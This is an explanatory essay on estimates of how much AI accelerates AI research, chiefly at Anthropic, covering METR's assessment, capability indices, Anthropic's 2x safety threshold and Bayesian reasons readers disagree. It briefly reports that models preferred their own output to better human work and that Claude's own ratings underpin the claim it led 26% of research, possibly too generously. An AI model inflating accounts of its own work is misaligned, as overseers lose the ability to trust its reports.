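Anthropic's eightfold increase is also an average over everyone who contributes code, so the typical researcher's increase may differ. Suppose half the contributors work on products and half on research, and both groups used to write the same amount. If output rose 13-fold in the product group and threefold in the research group, the average would still be eightfold, but the researchers' uplift would be the square root of 3, or 1.73x. Kwa thinks such differences matter only if the gains are concentrated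 in non-research jobs. Rush considers the issue more serious than Kwa does, and his concern is reasonable because Anthropic also builds commercial products.

If coding took half of researchers' time, Kwa's conclusion holds as long as useful code has grown at least fourfold. That much growth is plausible, but an eightfold rise in lines of code doesn't establish it. His central estimate of 2.5x already allows for some of these problems. It leaves out any help AI gives with other work, which would raise the true figure.

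### From faster researchers to faster progress

To get from researcher uplift to the laboratory's pace of progress, Kwa borrows another Cobb-Douglas formula from Greenblatt, which combines labour with computing power:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Kwa keeps computing power fixed to isolate the effect of AI, so the second term is 1. An uplift of 2.83x then gives an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. To double the pace, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa uses this to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

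The weights Greenblatt proposed in his April post for Redwood Research are based on judgement rather than measurement, and he considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either direction. His formula covers only progress in algorithms, meaning better methods for building models. He attributes about a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers work faster. In his model, the overall speedup is one-third plus two-thirds of the algorithmic speedup.

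| Weight on labour | Algorithmic speedup from 2.83x uplift | Overall speedup from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.24x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 1.51x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 1.71x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Kwa compares his 3.5x with Anthropic's threshold for overall progress, but Greenblatt estimates that reaching that threshold takes 5.3x. As he understands it, the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8x. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be 40x if it meant the 4x from its staff survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, since he thinks a true researcher uplift of 40x would much more than double progress. He allows that Anthropic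 may have meant a survey answer of 40x, which could correspond to a much smaller real uplift.

Computing power could also limit research more than Cobb-Douglas implies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the CES rule to labour and computing power. With ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make algorithmic progress only about 30 times as fast without more computing power. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speedup of about 2x to 100x. But those estimates come from the wider economy, and AI research may work differently.

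The choice of ρ matters less for the uplift Kwa estimates than for larger ones. With Greenblatt's weights and ρ = −0.4, the value the research group Epoch AI has used, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up algorithmic progress by 1.68x instead of 1.77x. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take an uplift of 4.3x. With ρ = −1, the 2.83x uplift still gives a 1.55x speedup, but doubling the pace would take an uplift of 11x.

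In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR about a paper they had written with seven other economists. They call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. They consider several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which alone would multiply research input by about 1.6 each year (3^0.45). If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, the combined input would be 5.1 times as large, even though AI's own contribution would only just have reached 2x. Progress wouldn't necessarily be five times as fast, because new ideas get harder to find, so some of the extra effort goes into keeping up the old pace.

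Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the uplift from how fast models are improving. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and from this she estimates that algorithmic progress sped up by two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally, the uplift would be the square of that, or roughly 4x to 9x. She guesses that it had reached about 10x by November, because each further improvement takes more work to find.

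That is far above Kwa's estimate for the spring. Newer models and help with work other than coding could explain part of the difference. But Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for research grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to match. If both grow by the same factor, algorithmic progress speeds up by that factor too, so a two- to threefold acceleration needs only a 2x to 3x uplift.

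## Whether AI laboratories are progressing faster

Cotra and Tadepalli both start from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. One advantage of this evidence over surveys and counts of code is that models are what the laboratory is trying to produce. But using it requires measuring how much better one model is than another, then working out how much of any acceleration AI caused.

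### METR's access to Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

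METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), but it did see their scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still see Claude Mythos Preview as a single jump, with progress before and after it at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that account because they continue the faster trend.

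Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

### Turning test scores into a pace

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A single test can't track several years of progress, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The index uses item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its simplest form:

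expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above scores 73%, and a model two units below scores 12%.

Researchers can compare models that took different tests, provided that enough models link the tests by taking more than one. For example, if one model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, the hard test must be two units harder. If a later model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, it must be two units more capable than the first. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link these tests to Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic's index scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

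To measure acceleration, researchers plot the scores over time, fit one straight line before a certain date and another after it, and divide the second slope by the first. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9x. METR's main estimate is also 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. This implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two.

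The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. The index has no natural unit like a metre, so the measured size of a gain depends on that assumption. Suppose three models released a year apart score 40, 50 and 69, so that the second year's gain is 1.9 times the first. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the method assumed, the last model's score might be 62, which would lower the ratio to 1.2 without changing the models' order. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and it said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Progress has therefore probably accelerated, but the index can't be used to determine by how much.

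The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing a straight line with several alternatives, including curves that steepen gradually and a line that bends only if the data justify it. If Anthropic's pace had risen steadily from 1x to 2.8x over the year, the average would still be 1.9x, but the pace at the end would be much higher than METR's figure.

The tests are also getting too easy, which makes recent gains harder to see. By the formula above, a model four units above a test scores 98.2% and one five units above scores 99.3%, a difference that a few badly marked questions could hide. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment and colleagues wrote about public models and also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

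When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so their scores make a poor comparison. Only the first explanation would be a reason to reduce the estimate for Anthropic.

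### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1x to 1.9x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7x:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Some of the reasoning is public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main factor later.

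The 80% is therefore METR's judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but not the possibility that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli thinks this extra computing power explains much of the acceleration.

METR's account is mostly about AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", early hints that this could soon change.

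### What readers can't check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR was allowed to disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

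Readers can therefore see how uncertain the index is, but not the other evidence that led most of METR's team to settle on about 2x. They also can't judge METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic redacted, as Cotra notes. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is very important for forecasting, but readers can't check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

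Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions also let the company METR was assessing control what the public sees. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and thinks the US Congress should demand the full version.

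METR's reading of the hidden evidence deserves some trust. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the reading is probably not just wishful thinking.

### Just below two, or about two

Anthropic published its own estimate in a Risk Report in August 2026, three months before METR's assessment came out. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic put AI's effect on its research at less than 2x. METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than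 two".

The central estimate of 1.97x can accurately be called either "below two" or "about two", and the uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 gap between it and 2x. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5x to 2.8x as a rough range of probabilities, there is about a 40% to 50% chance that the true figure exceeds 2x. "Below two" is correct for the central estimate but suggests much more confidence than anyone had.

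| Date in 2026 | Source | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | "Well short of" a doubling due to AI |
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Significantly faster with AI, but less than 2x |
| August | Anthropic's private Risk Report | Central estimate just below 2x, but above 2x plausible |
| Late September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| November | METR | About 2x the earlier rate; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

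The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2x. By Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A small difference in the estimate, or in how someone rounds it, can therefore change whether the company says it has crossed the threshold.

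METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. METR's criticism is persuasive, because a warning may not be early if it comes only when the company is sure the pace has doubled. METR (2026) had already complained that the February Risk Report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it.

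Anthropic said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported. Its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR's 1.9x uses a different baseline from the policy's threshold, though. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, the ratio under the policy would be about 1.6x. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But AI was already giving some help before October 2025. If it had raised the pace by 10%, recent progress would be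 about 2.1x the pace without AI.

Overall progress can also double without AI being responsible for all of the increase. By the calculation above, METR's main estimates would put AI's own effect at about 1.7x, so "AI has not doubled our pace" and "our pace has about doubled" could both be true. It is unclear from Cotra's summary of the policy whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

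News reports can leave out these distinctions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how well these reflect broader abilities.

Mowshowitz worries about what happens when a company reaches such a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he expects laboratories to change or ignore a limit if crossing it seems harmless, and to treat it as crossed if a model seems dangerous even below it. That might lead to sensible decisions, but it would defeat the purpose of agreeing in advance what to do.

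### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speedup in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

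A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI helping to build its successors, which requires much less than an AI system developing its successor alone.

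AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, because new ideas get harder to find. If Google DeepMind's progress would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate without AI, and AI made it 1.25 times as fast, the two effects would cancel and the index would keep rising in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of models released after the October report, or speaking more loosely than the report did. The October statement is better evidence about pace because it refers to a measured trend, but it is still the company's account of its own work.

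Google DeepMind's result is compatible with METR's because the laboratories may actually differ, but it makes it risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted a joint statement warning about acceleration, signed by Anthropic's chief executive and people linked to Google and OpenAI. The signatories said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has said about itself. Neither source gives a figure for OpenAI's current pace.

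A Redwood Research post predicted that Anthropic was getting a larger speedup than OpenAI because Anthropic's best internal models helped more with engineering. One reader questioned this. In that reader's experience, OpenAI's public models were better at difficult engineering and mathematics, although Claude would work longer without stopping. The prediction is a guess, and experience with public models can't show which company's unreleased models are more useful.

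### Whether AI can choose what to try next

A laboratory can run experiments quickly and still waste its computing power on the wrong ones. How much further research speeds up may therefore depend on whether models acquire "research taste", as Favaro and Clark expect.

Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with researchers' choices on 129 decisions about what to do next in real research. Claude's suggestion was better in 51% of cases with an earlier model and 64% with a later one. The small sample makes the 95% interval around the 64% wide, from about 56% to 72%, but all of it is above 50%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the later model's lead over the researchers.

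A bigger problem is that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone on to take a detour, so the human choices were worse than usual. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and 20 of them lead to detours. If Claude does better on 64% of those 20, it improves about 13 decisions. But if it would have done worse on even a quarter of the other 80, following its advice on all 100 would have made 20 worse. The test therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers overall. It does give some evidence that Claude could help a researcher who is going wrong, and the increase from 51% suggests that it is getting better at this.

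In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a very fast increase, but like the share of code written by AI, the figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Even if that 26% needed no human time, researchers could do the same work at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), and supervision reduces that gain. Claude may also be leading the easier or less important projects, which would fit METR's finding that AI couldn't yet contribute much to the most important parts of training on its own.

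Claude models also supplied the ratings behind the 26%. They could be applying too loose a standard for what counts as leading a project, and Anthropic's estimate depends on the accuracy of their ratings.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgement from programming more cleanly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, people or AI models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, which is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

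They found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, models would have matched the best human attempts around the middle of 2026. This matters for the argument that scarce chips hold progress back, because a laboratory that chooses its experiments better gets more out of the same chips. In the formula Kwa borrows from Greenblatt, making all experimental computing power 2.3 times as effective would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast, even if researchers worked no faster.

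That probably overstates what a laboratory would gain today. Anthropic's researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did, and they can already get advice from Claude. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the eight tasks, so the study didn't test whether the models could identify problems worth studying.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of Claude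 to rate how much of its research Claude led.

Epoch AI's tasks come from one research group whose work differs from training models, so the results may be weak evidence about Anthropic. The tasks also require a finished piece of work. Someone can choose experiments well and still write a report that misses the main point, which may be why the models did so much better on *TasteVal*.

But Epoch AI's test also suggests a weakness in the index behind METR's estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's public index, yet Fable averaged 17 percentage points more on Epoch AI's real tasks, so models with the same index score can differ a lot at research. Something similar may have happened inside Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August Risk Report disclosed an internal model that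 Anthropic didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that this model was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it mainly for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If laboratories start training models for their own research, an index of general ability could miss much of the acceleration.

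## Why the same evidence leaves readers apart

Within four days of METR publishing its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, while Mowshowitz said it changed his views only slightly. Both had read it closely and agreed on what METR had found, but Mowshowitz had expected those findings, while Cotra's estimates had been lower.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, describes how much evidence should change someone's beliefs. It also shows how sensible people can read the same study correctly and still disagree.

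### Weak evidence and firm opinions

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Someone who gives a claim an 80% chance has odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind.

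In an example with invented numbers, a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has at least doubled researchers' output, and an enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance. Both then read a study whose result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| | Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Enthusiast | 80% | 4 | 6 | 86% |

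The sceptic and the enthusiast agree on how strong the study's evidence is, but it hardly narrows the gap between them. It would take seven independent studies of this strength to bring the sceptic up to 80%, and by then the enthusiast would be at 99%. There are also fewer independent studies than there appear to be. Anthropic's staff polls, for example, all come from one company, so a bias in one is probably in the others too.

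Much stronger evidence would bring the sceptic and the enthusiast close to agreement. A result 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the sceptic's confidence to 93% and the enthusiast's to over 99%. If readers still disagree after many studies, the reason may just be that the studies are weak.

The rule also explains how Cotra and Mowshowitz could value METR's assessment equally and react so differently. Suppose the assessment is four times as likely to appear if Anthropic has sped up substantially than if it hasn't. A reader who gave a substantial speedup a 30% chance moves to 63%, while one who gave it 90% moves to 97%. Mowshowitz says that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake before, but that doesn't follow, because things a good forecaster gives a 30% chance should still happen 30% of the time.

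### Doubts about the instrument

People who start with the same view and accept the same result can still disagree about how strongly it supports a claim. In a second invented example, Ana and Ben both give the claim a 50% chance, then see a survey in which researchers report a 3x gain. Ana thinks such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she moves to 75%. Ben thinks researchers would report large gains either way. He puts the chance of such a report at 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, a ratio of 1.06, so he moves only to 51%.

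Ben's numbers could come from a single doubt. Suppose that in a survey that tracks the truth, a report of a large gain has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. In a survey that doesn't track it, the chance is 90% either way. Ana is certain that surveys like this one track the truth, and Ben gives that only one chance in twelve:

1/12 × 0.30 + 11/12 × 0.90 = 0.85

If all such surveys share the same flaw, repeating them won't persuade Ben. Four surveys reporting large gains would take Ana to 99%, but no number of them could take Ben above about 52%, because he expects surveys that don't work to report large gains too. More evidence of the same kind would therefore widen their disagreement.

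### When people move in opposite directions

Ana's and Ben's beliefs shift in the same direction, but in belief polarisation, people with opposing views see the same data and both become surer that they were right. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can follow from Bayes' rule, although many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational.

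One of their examples is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two people glance at the board and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

This requires a background factor that affects the data even when the truth of the claim is held fixed. Here the factor is which player has which colour. If the data depended only on who was the stronger player, and both people agreed on how, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction.

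Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. One possible explanation is that each group thinks most experts disagree with it. Suppose a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, but bias makes its result random if they are wrong. Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. The contradiction is therefore evidence against the experts, which each group takes as support for its own view. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to about 12%.

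The same could happen with AI. A programmer who thinks most experts dismiss AI and another who thinks most experts oversell it could both read METR's 2025 trial alongside a very favorable company poll, and each could become more confident in their own view. Published reactions, however, look more like Ana and Ben's, with one person changing their view a lot and another hardly at all.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by asking 417 participants to diagnose a fictional patient. The four possible diseases fell into two classes, and a chart showed which were common. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, so an ideal reasoner would distrust the test for the rare disease and become more confident in the likelier class. When participants also had to choose which test to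 believe, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests favoured neither view. Without that question, more participants lost confidence than gained it. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support".

*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 314 people. Again, more people became surer than in the control group, 45% against 31%. But an ideal reasoner's certainty would have risen from 65% to 83%, and on average participants' certainty barely rose compared with the control group's. The model that best fitted their responses was limited to two possibilities at a time. So people can polarise for good reasons, but in this experiment they did so less than ideal reasoners would have.

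It also follows from the standard theory that if you expect a book to make you more confident of a claim, you should be more confident already. Yet people expect such shifts in their own opinions all the time. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) recalls having books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker on his shelf and knowing that Piketty's would make him less optimistic about the economic system and Pinker's more.

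Dorst argues that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous. His example is a word with missing letters. If you find a word that fits, you know the puzzle has a solution. If you don't, you may have missed one, so you should lower your confidence only a little. Over many puzzles, your average confidence will predictably rise. He thinks arguments work similarly when people find it easier to spot flaws on one side than on the other.

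Something like this probably happens with AI. A programmer who uses agents every day will quickly notice what is out of date in the 2025 trial, while a statistician will quickly notice the flaws in a staff poll. Both may be right about every flaw they find and still end up disagreeing more. Even specialists struggle with the evidence from inside Anthropic. METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret it.

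### The beliefs behind the published reactions

Few people who reacted to these studies gave the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, so we have to infer their background beliefs from what they wrote.

How readers interpret the slowdown result depends largely on how far they think people can trust their own experience. In July 2025, after a month of intensive AI-assisted coding, the developer Les Orchard wrote that the finding "directly contradicts my experience". Orchard wondered about having "drunk too much Kool-Aid", but also objected that the sample was small and the setting very specific. Newman, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, concluded instead that people who say AI has sped them up might be wrong. Newman has the better argument on this point, because the trial's participants also felt faster despite the slowdown. Orchard's experience would be stronger evidence if it included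 a measurement, or if the work was very different from the trial participants'.

METR's February 2026 update split readers in a similar way. Bowley considered the experiment compromised. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's warning about the data, then describes the gain as "pretty significant". The blogger's confidence comes from using the tools, and the post says that anyone who has used the newer ones knows the difference is "night and day". The blogger also assumed that METR's participants had used Claude Opus 4.5, but the experiment began about three months before that model came out.

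Even if Bowley is right to reject the 18% figure, METR could still be right to change its view, because it based the change partly on conversations with participants.

How readers interpret Anthropic's staff polls depends mainly on how much they think people exaggerate. Todd doubted the 4x figure because of METR's trial, and because the people who answered were likely to be the heaviest users. Todd also expected a lower number because Claude Opus 4.6 could, at the time, complete only tasks of about an hour with 80% reliability. Todd thought this would let researchers automate less than half of their work, which would make them less than twice as productive.

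Cotra gives the polls more weight. She notes that her estimate of about 10x fits well with Anthropic staff's informal reports of about 12x. But the match supports her estimate only if staff would have reported a different figure had her estimate been wrong. Correcting the 12x for the error in the 2025 trial gives about 8x if the error is a ratio, but only about 2.1x if it is a fixed difference.

Readers interpret the counts of code differently depending on whether they think researchers spend their time sensibly. Kwa assumes they mostly do, while someone who thinks people write code for fun would expect the count to rise whether or not research sped up. Kwa's critic Nate Rush also works at METR and looked at the same public figure, so neither a different employer nor secret data explains their disagreement.

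### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Not all of this disagreement is reasonable. Misreading is the easiest fault to check, since anyone can go back to the source. The review that misinterpreted METR's minus sign made a plain error. Correcting such an error shows whether a reader's conclusion depended on it, because a conclusion that rested on something else will stay the same.

Commercial interest is harder to detect, because companies also have real information that outsiders lack. One way to detect it is to compare what a company tells different audiences. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, and sounded surer of this in its public Risk Report than in the private version. New evidence can't explain that, because these are two versions of one report. The difference could reflect commercial interest, caution about confidential data or careless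 editing. It is also unclear whether reporting rapid progress would help the company, since it attracts both investors and regulators.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Jern and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which someone becomes surer whatever happens, like a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether it lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify this, because if one result would raise your confidence, the opposite result has to lower it. Anyone with a firm view on AI can therefore test themselves by naming a result that would make them less sure, preferably before they see the next study.

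Another test is to imagine that the same method had produced the opposite result. Someone who dismisses METR's trial because it had only sixteen developers shouldn't rely on Anthropic's poll about Claude Opus 4.6, which had sixteen respondents. Goedecke (2025), in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, does well on this test. He often complains about AI studies and the slowdown surprised him, but he praised METR's trial for using then-current tools.

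Some apparent double standards are reasonable, though. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust enthusiastic reports from company leaders, but cite a data scientist at Block who reported very limited gains. Ben would also give more weight to reports of small gains, because he expects people to exaggerate. He thinks a survey has a 10% chance of finding no large gain if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, so that result would lower his confidence in the claim from 50% to 40%. A report of large gains would move him much less. But someone who thinks self-reports are pure noise should ignore the low ones too.

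Motives may also affect what people believe before they see the evidence. In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues told some of their 1,206 participants that one of two explanations for a local problem would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. They found no clear sign that the tax information changed how people responded to the test results, and adding motivated reasoning to their model made it fit worse. But liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to blame human activity for acid soil and lakes, whichever explanation the background information favoured. Gelpí and colleagues treat their findings about initial beliefs as preliminary. If the same is true of beliefs about AI, a company's interests could shape what its staff believe before a study appears, even if they then read it fairly.

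### Views that moved and disputes that went away

Readers' starting opinions don't fully determine their conclusions, since some people changed their minds between 2025 and 2026. Judge went from thinking AI made him faster to doubting it, while Cotra and METR's trial team moved the other way. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to say whether AI progress was accelerating. He listed what to watch over the next three months, and naming tests in advance makes the results harder to explain away. His list included whether the next one or two major models were also above trend, whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast, and whether the price of computing power kept rising. Later models did stay above the old trend on Anthropic's index, and by November Todd no longer thought it was too early to say.

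The Bayesian account has the opposite weakness of explaining too much, because almost any reaction can be made to look rational by someone with enough freedom to invent background beliefs. Jern and colleagues accept this and say only that their explanation of the death-penalty experiment is plausible. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) takes a stricter approach, fitting this kind of model to experimental data on climate change beliefs to identify what makes people's beliefs diverge. The published reactions to AI studies are too sparse for that, and they rarely record what someone believed about both AI and the study's method before reading the result.

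Other disputes arise because the two sides are answering different questions. Kwa and Anthropic disagreed in this way when one estimated researchers' output and the other estimated the company's overall pace. Todd gives another example. Outsiders estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, but on Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd wondered which index to trust. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores, which the outsiders had converted to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Anthropic could have been speeding up while the best models across the industry kept improving at their usual rate.
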